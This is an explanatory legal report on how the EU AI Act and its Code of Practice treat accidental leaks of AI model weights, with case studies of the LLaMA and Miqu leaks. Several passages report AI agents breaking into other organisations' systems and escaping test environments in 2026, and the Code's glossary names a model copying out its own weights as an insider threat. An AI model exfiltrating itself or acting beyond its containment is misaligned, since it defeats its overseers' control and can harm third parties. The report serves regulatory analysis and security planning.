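# Accidental leakage of AI model weights under the EU AI Act

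## What the AI Act says about model leakage

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems and their uses, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and agents. That chapter places extra duties, including cybersecurity, on the companies that build the most capable of these models. The Act's preamble lists "accidental model leakage" among the things this cybersecurity should take into account. The Act does not define the phrase, but in its ordinary sense it means that a model's weights leave their holder's control by mistake.

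### Why a leaked model stays leaked

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Training starts with random values and adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts that text well. The model's abilities depend almost entirely on these numbers. The program that runs them is short by comparison, and for many models a competent engineer could rewrite it from published descriptions. Someone who copies the weights therefore has the model without having paid to train it, and needs only suitable hardware to run it. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes and a trillion take up two terabytes, and either will fit on a portable drive.

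Providers (the Act's word for the companies or bodies that develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the EU market) often keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. They can then refuse dangerous requests, ban abusive users or switch the model off. They can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. Whoever holds the copy can also train it further to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

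Once a model's weights are public, the provider has no practical way to get them back. On a file-sharing network, every downloader can become a new source, as happened with the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. A takedown request can remove a link or a hosted file, but not the copies people have already made. The provider cannot disable leaked weights the way it can change a leaked password, and they keep working even if it trains a better model. Developers of open-weight models accept this when they publish their weights on purpose. An accidental leak is just as permanent, but it happens without anyone having decided that the model was safe to release.

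### Which models the duty covers

The Act's cybersecurity duty for models applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act's definition of that risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, refers to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and to effects on the EU market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the many products built on the model. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

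It is less clear how the Act applies to unreleased models, which matters for leaks because a company's newest weights may exist for months before any customer sees the model. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy association IAPP, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that loses the weights of a model it kept for internal use could argue that it never placed the model on the market, because that means supplying it commercially and losing the weights does not count as supply.

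That argument is plausible given the Act's wording, but other material counts against it. The preamble refers to protection along the "entire model lifecycle", and the European Commission tells providers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which may be well before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised a similar doubt in October about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point.

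### From Article 55 to Recital 115

The binding rule is in Article 55(1), which requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and, in point (d), secure the model. In the wording of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a provider must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Point (d) does not mention weights, theft or leaks, or specify what level of protection is adequate. Until the EU has a harmonised standard, providers may rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document from July 2025, to show that they comply.

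The detail is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble in which the legislature gives its reasons. The *Recital 114* page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act contains only the general statement that providers of these models should have obligations aimed at "ensuring an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", whether they offer the model alone or inside a product. The Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leakage alongside unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. Writers sometimes mistakenly cite Recital 114 for accidental leakage.

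Recital 115 also lists ways providers could secure weights, algorithms, servers and data sets: operational security, cybersecurity policies, technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access. The measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", but the word "could" means that none is compulsory. They aren't specific to accidents, though access controls help prevent both accidental leaks by employees and theft.

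The sentence about leakage concerns protection related to "systemic risks associated with malicious use or attacks", yet the first item it lists is an accident. The natural reading is that a leak can be accidental even if what follows is malicious. For example, an engineer might set the wrong permission on a storage folder by mistake, and a criminal group that finds the folder might use its contents to cause serious harm.

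The surrounding text supports this reading. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists misuse, model security, release and distribution strategies, and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. A leak is relevant to each of these. The reading also fits the items listed alongside leakage in Recital 115. One of them, circumventing a model's safety measures, involves no loss of weights but can enable misuse, as a leak can.

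Applied strictly, however, this reading would exclude leaks that later cause harm without malice. For example, a hobbyist might run leaked weights as an agent without the provider's safeguards, and the agent might damage other people's systems. Recital 110 includes unintended problems of control among the systemic risks, so the legislature considered such harms. Article 55(1)(d) is not restricted to malicious risks, and a recital's narrower wording cannot limit it. The reference to malicious use is better read as the main reason for concern about leaks than as a limit on which leaks count.

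Under the Act, protection should "duly consider" leakage, which is much weaker than preventing it. A provider can properly weigh the danger of a leak when choosing protections and still suffer one. If the legislature had written "prevent", every leak would count as a failure. Under the current wording, a provider could even conclude that a very costly safeguard against an unlikely error is not worth having, although "duly" implies that it must make that decision with care proportionate to the model's danger.

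### How much a recital can do

In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions. The Court added in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04, 2005) that a recital cannot justify reading a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording. A recital may still help to interpret a rule, but it cannot itself be a rule (*Casa Fleischhandel*, 215/88, 1989).

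The word "adequate" is open enough to leave a lot for a recital to clarify. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of a different part of the Code, sets out the common methods of interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. Under all of these methods, Article 55(1)(d) seems to cover accidents. Securing a file ordinarily includes not publishing it by mistake. The surrounding text includes Recital 115, and in related law the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defined a cyber threat to include potential events and circumstances as well as deliberate actions. The purpose is to limit systemic risk, and weights that leak by accident are as useful to a criminal as stolen ones. However, the study also applies the principle of proportionality, which would limit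 how much a provider must spend on preventing unlikely mistakes.

The Commission could fine a provider that ignored leakage, but it would have to show that the provider's protection fell below an adequate level under Article 55(1)(d). It could not fine the provider for breaching Recital 115, because recitals impose no obligations, but it could cite the recital as evidence that adequate protection includes guarding against leaks. The provider would then find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A provider whose access controls actually prevent accidental leaks would be in a much better position, even if the word "leakage" did not appear in its policies.

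### Dates, powers and fines

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. It does so through the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 111(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the weights of such a model leak before then, the provider may not yet have had to comply with Article 55.

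The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It did not change when enforcement begins for general-purpose models. A European Commission press release from the end of July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), confirms the August date. The postponements it lists concern high-risk AI systems, whose rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

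The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, which incorporates the Omnibus, it may demand the documentation a provider has drawn up under Article 55 and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. A provider that has never considered leakage would have no information about it to provide.

The Commission may also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets the procedure and allows the Commission to request access to the weights, which could create another place from which they might leak. The regulation partly addresses this risk by requiring the Commission to check an expert's security protocols before the appointment and the expert to maintain them throughout. But the Commission may also require a provider to disable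 logging of its access where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation make this necessary, and an investigator would want those logs after a leak.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". If a model's weights have leaked, a recall order can make the provider stop offering the model, but it cannot retrieve the copies other people hold.

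Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The fixed sum therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently". Because negligence is enough, a provider could be fined even if it did not intend the weights to leak, though the infringement would be the inadequate protection and not the leak itself.

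Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts only when it ends. If the infringement is poor security, the period should start when the provider fixes it, even though the leaked weights stay public indefinitely. Requests for information and other investigative steps restart the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

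The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information that covered model security. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how leading developers protect their models and infrastructure, so that neither humans nor AI can steal the model. She did not mention accidental leaks.

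The Commission later sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of incidents involving their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked, among other things, how the two companies had changed their security practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal probes could open that month. Those cases concern agents that broke into other organisations' systems, not weights leaking from a developer's own systems.

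It would also be hard to start a case about an accidental leak before the leak had happened. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

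## What counts as an accidental leak

Recital 115 lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, which usually differ in whether anyone intended the weights to get out and whether that person had a right to hold them.

| Kind of incident | Did anyone intend the weights to get out? | Did that person have a right to hold them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | No | Usually yes, for whoever made the mistake | An engineer copies weights to a storage folder and leaves it public by mistake |
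| Unauthorised release | Yes | Yes | A researcher with an approved copy posts it on a file-sharing network |
| Model theft | Yes | No | A hacker breaks into a server and copies the weights |
| Unauthorised access | Not necessarily | No | An outsider uses a contractor's password to send requests to an unreleased model |

Unauthorised access fits the scheme least well, because the weights may never leave the server. According to the vendor Centuri, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced limited testing. This access let them use the model but did not give them a copy of it.

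A criminal who copies the files from the engineer's public folder may also be committing theft, so one incident can be both an accidental leak and a theft. If the engineer closes the folder before anyone finds it, the weights were exposed but did not leak, though the company can only be sure if it logged the downloads. Access to the weights does not by itself give someone the right to hold them, so an employee who works with them every day and takes a copy to a competitor has stolen them.

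### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the models under a noncommercial research licence, with access "on a case-by-case basis" for academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta sent those it approved a link to the weights. Meta was taking an unusual risk by handing out the files, since Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models on their own servers at the time.

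The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent (a file-sharing link) of the models on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Analytics India Magazine names the poster as "llamanon" and dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, where Meta had published the code for running the model. Anyone can propose such a change, and the page's owner decides whether to accept it. The proposal's title began "save bandwidth by using a torrent", and the proposal included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the form.

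Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, said in an interview he later published that he looked through the first files to arrive while waiting for the torrent to finish. Among them he found a working download link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. He used it to download the weights directly from Meta and told others about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes after deciding to replace the link, Presser had put a full copy on a commercial storage service. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded LLaMA as a result. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched.

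Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company stood by its release strategy. Meta also tried to remove copies. On 20 March 2023, a contractor sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, which named Presser's download project and complained of "unauthorized distribution". GitHub applied the notice to that project and its derivatives, 403 repositories in all.

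Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the U.S. Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak on 6 June 2023. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's systems without giving them the weights.

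Meta became more open after LLaMA leaked. In July 2023 it released the weights of Llama 2 to the public and licensed them for most commercial uses, and it published larger models the following year. Meta had therefore lost control of LLaMA less than five months before it gave away a better model.

### The harms people predicted

Many people expected the leak to cause harm quickly. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called using LLaMA for spam or disinformation "eminently possible". The senators also warned of fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

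The harms on record from the first months are much smaller. The senators gave the example of people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there. They also cited Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA, which its makers took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. *Runaway LLaMA* describes another chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, but its creator said he had downloaded the model legitimately. The article also reports that a programmer got the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote at the time that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models, not counting student cheating or websites full of AI-written spam.

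No public report has linked a major fraud or cyberattack to the leaked copies. This is only weak evidence that they did no harm, because a scam message doesn't show which model wrote it, and after July 2023 anyone who wanted an uncontrolled model could download Llama 2. More recent evidence concerns models that developers published on purpose. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted 75 new models without guardrails on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Criminals will be using some of those models, but that is little evidence of what the 2023 leak added.

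LLaMA was also a weak model by current standards, so the uneventful aftermath of its leak is poor evidence that a leak of a 2026 model that can find and exploit software flaws would be equally uneventful.

### Accident or unauthorised release?

Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA, and Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source. The best evidence is the link inside the torrent. Meta sent such links to people it had approved, so whoever made the torrent had probably received the weights from Meta. Presser drew the same conclusion and doubted that a Meta employee was responsible, though he was partly guessing at how the approval system worked.

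Whoever leaked LLaMA made a torrent and posted it on a message board, which takes several deliberate steps. If the leaker was an approved user, the answer to both questions is yes, and the leak was an unauthorised release. The leaker probably did include a personal download link by accident, since it could have allowed Meta to trace the leak.

Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process could describe an approved researcher who shared a copy, or someone who gained approval under a false name. The second case would be closer to theft, because that person had no real right to the weights, and it would still not be an accident.

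The word "accidental" could arguably be used more loosely. CyberScoop called the leak an "unintended release", which it was from Meta's side, because Meta did not want the public to have the weights and lost control of them by misjudging the people it gave them to. The senators' complaint fits this view, because it treats the leak as a foreseeable result of Meta's choices and not just one person's breach of trust. A provider decides how many people get a copy, even though it cannot control the motives of everyone who holds one.

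However, the looser use is too broad. Developers don't intend thefts either, so it would count theft as an accident, and Recital 115 would not have needed to list the two separately. Accidental and deliberate leaks also require different precautions. Making storage private by default guards against an engineer's mistake, but it would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because the leaker already had a copy. Meta could have prevented that leak by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers use the model there. The stricter use is therefore better, even though a provider has to consider both dangers under the recital.

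### Would today's Act have covered LLaMA?

LLaMA's training fell well short of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text) and then by six. Each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for the largest model. Rounding the first figure to 65 billion gives:

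6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

That is about one-eighteenth of the threshold. An estimate from the hardware is also below the threshold. Touvron and colleagues used 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days. Each chip can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format usually used for training. Even at full speed throughout, the chips would have done about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, less than an eighth of the threshold.

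The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 would therefore not have applied automatically. The Commission could still have designated LLaMA, and could have argued for this in early 2023 because Touvron and colleagues called their largest model "competitive with the best models" of the time. LLaMA is far less capable than the best models of 2026. Meta could also have argued that giving copies to selected researchers under a noncommercial licence did not place the model on the market.

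### Other leaks of weights

Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. Around 28 January a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The files were a quantised copy of an older model, with the weights stored less precisely so that it would run on cheaper hardware. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace where a copy came from. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand the model's removal.

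Mistral licenses weights to customers, as Mensch explains in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, so the customer could legitimately hold a copy. If Mensch's account is right, this too was an unauthorised release. The press again used the looser sense. Dataconomy wrote that the employee "accidentally leaked" the model, and The Decoder titled its article *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. It is hard to see how anyone could upload, name and advertise a model by accident. Meta and Mistral each lost their weights through someone outside the company who had obtained a copy with its approval, so security on the developer's own servers could not have stopped either leak.

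In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2 and deleted them a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. The researchers meant to publish the weights, so this was not strictly an accidental leak, but Microsoft's rules did not yet allow the release. A release system that blocked publication without a recorded test result would have prevented the early release.

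Llama 3.1 405B is the most likely candidate for an accidental leak of a model above the Act's threshold. The blogger thezvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?* gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A copy of almost 820 gigabytes appeared online the day before Meta published the model in July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* attributes the leak to a Hugging Face repository, but puts "accidentally" in quotation marks and calls the leak alleged. Because the cause is unconfirmed, the case cannot count as a clear accident. The leak also did little damage, since Meta released the model the next day.

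### Accidental exposures in 2025 and 2026

No clear accidental leak of a frontier model's weights is on the public record, in these two years or earlier, but AI developers have exposed other things by mistake. In August 2025, details of OpenAI's gpt-oss models leaked days before the company published their weights. *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) mentions deleted repositories and configuration files, which describe a model's design but do not contain its weights.

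An exposure at Anthropic in March 2026 shows how an accidental leak could happen. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outsiders could reach close to 3,000 unpublished files through the content management system (CMS) behind the company's website. The system made each uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic had apparently forgotten to do so for some of them. The files included details of an unreleased model that Anthropic described as its most capable yet. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and secured the files after Fortune alerted it. It said the material did not involve its AI systems or core infrastructure. Weights stored in a system with the same default could leak in the same way.

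Anthropic later exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Source code can help a competitor copy a product or an attacker find flaws in it, but those files did not include a model. The same article describes an error at OpenAI that briefly put unreleased models, including GPT-5.5, in a menu of its coding tool Codex. Some developers tried GPT-5.5 before the entry disappeared, but its weights stayed with OpenAI. The 2026 incidents in which models acted outside their test environments, such as the one in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), concern the models' behavior rather than who obtained their weights.

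The public record of leaks is probably incomplete. KQED, writing about models that escaped their test environments, notes that no law in force requires developers to disclose such failures publicly. The serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires go to the authorities, not the public. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A developer that discovers a small leak has a reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would send people looking for the copies.

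## What the Code of Practice requires of providers

Article 55 requires "adequate" protection without describing it, so providers have to look for the detail in the Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers models with systemic risk. It sets out ten commitments, including the sixth on security and the ninth on incident reports.

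### Status and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission page that hosts the official chapters, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance by other means. But under the chapter's objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the Act reserves its formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The Commission could still find a signatory's security inadequate, though that would be awkward if the company had followed every measure in a Code the Commission had endorsed.

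In early September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. They must still comply with Article 55 for any model it covers, but they have to demonstrate their compliance in another way.

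The list doesn't show exactly who has accepted the security commitments. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider with no systemic-risk model and no plans to develop one may choose whether to sign the security chapter. Some of the smaller companies on the list may therefore have signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright.

### How accidents come into the Code

Under Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's lifecycle, so that the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" stay at an acceptable level. All three threats come from Recital 115, which the commitment cites along with Recital 114. Recital 115 lists accidental leakage first, but the commitment leaves it out.

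The Code of Practice covers accidental leakage through its definition of "insider threats". Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors its security is meant to protect against, including insider threats. The glossary defines these as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, "and/or accidental model leakage". Its examples of hostile insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and a model that copies out its own weights. The glossary also says that "including", the word Measure 6.1 uses to introduce insider threats, sets a minimum, so a signatory cannot leave them out of its goal.

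Accidents fit awkwardly here, because a Security Goal lists threat actors, and an engineer who sets the wrong permission isn't ordinarily considered one. A provider would also have a weak argument if it claimed that the "and/or" in the definition of insider threats lets it guard against hostile insiders alone. Anything that matches either half of the definition is an insider threat, so a goal that must cover insider threats must cover both halves. The chapter's recitals also favour covering both, because they call for an interpretation focused on reducing systemic risk.

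An appendix on the sources of systemic risk also lists "vulnerability to model exfiltration (e.g. model leakage/theft)". Providers should therefore consider leaks when they assess a model's risks, before they decide how to secure it.

### What the listed measures do about a mistake

Measure 6.2 requires security that meets the provider's goal, including the measures in Appendix 4. Most of these are meant to stop intruders, but several would also help against accidental leaks.

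| Measure | How it helps against an accident | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Internal registry of every device and location that stores weights | The security team knows which copies exist and can check each one | It misses copies that nobody recorded |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | The company learns that an engineer has put weights on a personal laptop | No alert if the weights are on a company server with the wrong permission |
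| Encryption in storage and in transit | A misplaced file is useless without the key | No protection if the engineer uploads a decrypted copy |
| Limits on who has access, with a check at least every six months | Fewer people are in a position to make the mistake | Authorised people make mistakes too |
| Security review of software that can reach the weights | Reviewers may find a tool that exposes files by default | Nobody may think to review a system that was never meant to hold weights |
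| Staff training on insider threats | Staff may recognise a leak and report it sooner | The training may cover only hostile insiders |

The gap in the alerts matters because one likely kind of accident happens on a company's own systems. If an engineer put weights in a system that makes uploads public by default, like the one behind Anthropic's exposure of files in March 2026, an alert for unmanaged devices might not go off. Appendix 4 does not specifically require storage to be private by default, or a second person to approve any transfer of weights out of secure storage. It does require strong access management and frequent red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and either might catch an open folder. It also requires a secure channel for outsiders to report security problems, and an outsider may well notice an exposed file first, as Fortune did in Anthropic's case.

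Appendix 4.4, "Insider threats", does less to prevent accidental leaks than its title and the glossary suggest. It lists background checks, training on recognising and reporting insider threats, sandboxes that isolate models, and checks for tampering with training data. Only training has an obvious use against human error. Background checks may reveal past fraud, but they can't predict an honest engineer's mistake. Sandboxes are meant to stop models from escaping, though they could also stop an AI agent from uploading weights by mistake during a legitimate task. The measures that help most are in the sections on protecting stored weights and controlling access to them.

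The measures in the appendix are a minimum, and the target is the Security Goal. If a provider has implemented every listed measure and an obvious route for accidental leaks remains, Measure 6.2 requires the provider to close it.

The sections on stored weights and access cover "unreleased" parameters, a term the glossary does not define. It most naturally means weights that the public cannot download, which would include copies a provider has sent to selected customers or researchers. Under that reading, if the Code had applied to LLaMA in 2023, Meta would have had to include every approved researcher's computers in a registry and control access to each one, which few providers could manage.

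Signatories may replace a measure listed in the appendix if they achieve its objective in another way. One such objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters". For example, a company might store its weights in a system that blocks all copying, and argue that it does not need a separate registry. It would have to justify this in its Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that signatories give the AI Office when they put a model on the market. Signatories may also phase in their security as a model becomes more capable, so an early training run may have weaker protection than the finished model.

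### Models that fall outside the commitment

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download, probably because a criminal gains little from a leaked model when a better one is freely available. The glossary narrows the exemption by requiring that the downloadable model itself be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and that the comparison be between individual versions. A provider that keeps an internal version without safety training must therefore compare that version separately, even if the version it sells is clearly weaker than a downloadable one.

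The Code does not explain how to decide whether one model is inferior to another. A model might score below an open-weight rival on most tests and still be better at finding software flaws. For a different exemption, which covers models that are about as safe as an earlier one, Samwald and colleagues require the new model to score no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences. Commitment 6 has no such test. A cautious provider would compare the capabilities that could cause systemic harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and claim the Commitment 6 exemption only if its model is weaker than the open-weight model on each of them.

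The best open-weight models are now some months behind the strongest closed ones. Commitment 6 therefore still covers the leading developers' newest models and their unreleased successors, whose loss would be the most dangerous, but probably no longer covers many of their older and smaller models. If the gap were six months, the commitment would stop covering a new frontier model about six months after its completion, even if the provider were still selling it. But the binding duty in Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, and exempt models remain subject to the Code's other commitments, including the one on incident reports.

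It is unclear whether a leaked model can trigger the exemption for weaker models, but the stronger argument is that it can. Suppose one company's best model leaks and spreads by torrent, and a competitor with a weaker model claims the exemption. The exemption depends on whether the better model's weights are "publicly available for download", and they are. The exemption's purpose supports the same reading, because criminals can use the leaked model however it became available. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises the exemption as applying to open-weight models on the market, which would exclude leaked ones, but the Code's wording has no such condition. This reading has the uncomfortable result that one company's accident could reduce its competitors' security duties.

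The company that suffered the leak should still have to secure the model. Under the Code, this duty ends once the model's parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The better reading is that only a deliberate release by the provider counts as making them publicly available. Secure deletion is something a provider does on purpose, and the Code uses similar wording elsewhere for a provider's decision to publish, listing "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safety measure. Read literally, the wording would end the duty as soon as anyone posted the weights, and a provider would benefit from its own failure.

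After a short exposure, a company may not know whether anyone copied the files, so it would be reckless to assume someone did and stop protecting them. Even if one version leaks, the company still has others to protect, such as a newer one or one without safeguards.

### When a provider must report a leak

Measure 9.3 requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the AI Office within five days. The glossary defines this exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or "an unauthorised actor". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

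Suppose an engineer authorised to handle a model's weights copies them to a folder that is public by mistake. At this stage, no unauthorised actor has accessed them. The definition depends on whether the actor was authorised, and the engineer was, even if the company had forbidden engineers to publish weights. If the company closes the folder and its logs show no downloads, the five-day deadline probably does not apply.

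The episode would still be what the Code calls a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses. A provider must reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, and update its Model Report if a near miss seriously undermines the case that those risks are acceptable. The AI Office would then receive the new version within five business days of its approval. The Office might therefore learn about an exposed folder weeks late, or never if the provider decided that the episode required neither step.

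If a stranger finds the folder and downloads the weights, the deadline should apply, because the stranger is an unauthorised actor. A company could object that the stranger took the weights from somewhere insecure, since they had already left "secure storage" when the engineer moved them. That reading would excuse a provider from reporting because it had been careless. It also fits badly with the appendix on risk sources, which gives leakage as an example of exfiltration. The provider should report the download if the loss of the model could cause systemic harm.

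The five days start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the download. The provider must report even without proof, because the duty also covers breaches that it suspects "with reasonable likelihood". Leaving a folder open for a week on a server without logs would probably meet that standard, but leaving it open for two minutes at an address nobody could guess might not. Good logs can show whether the provider has to report.

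The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the remaining systemic risk. Without the words "if possible", a leak of weights could never count as resolved. Other parts of the form suit leaks less well. For example, the final report must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, but no outputs are involved when a leak happens because weights were left in a public folder.

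The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower. Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on that list, and a file of weights is not by itself an AI system. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing meaning in the Code, so a signatory could argue that it need not report a leak until someone has used the weights to cause one of the listed harms.

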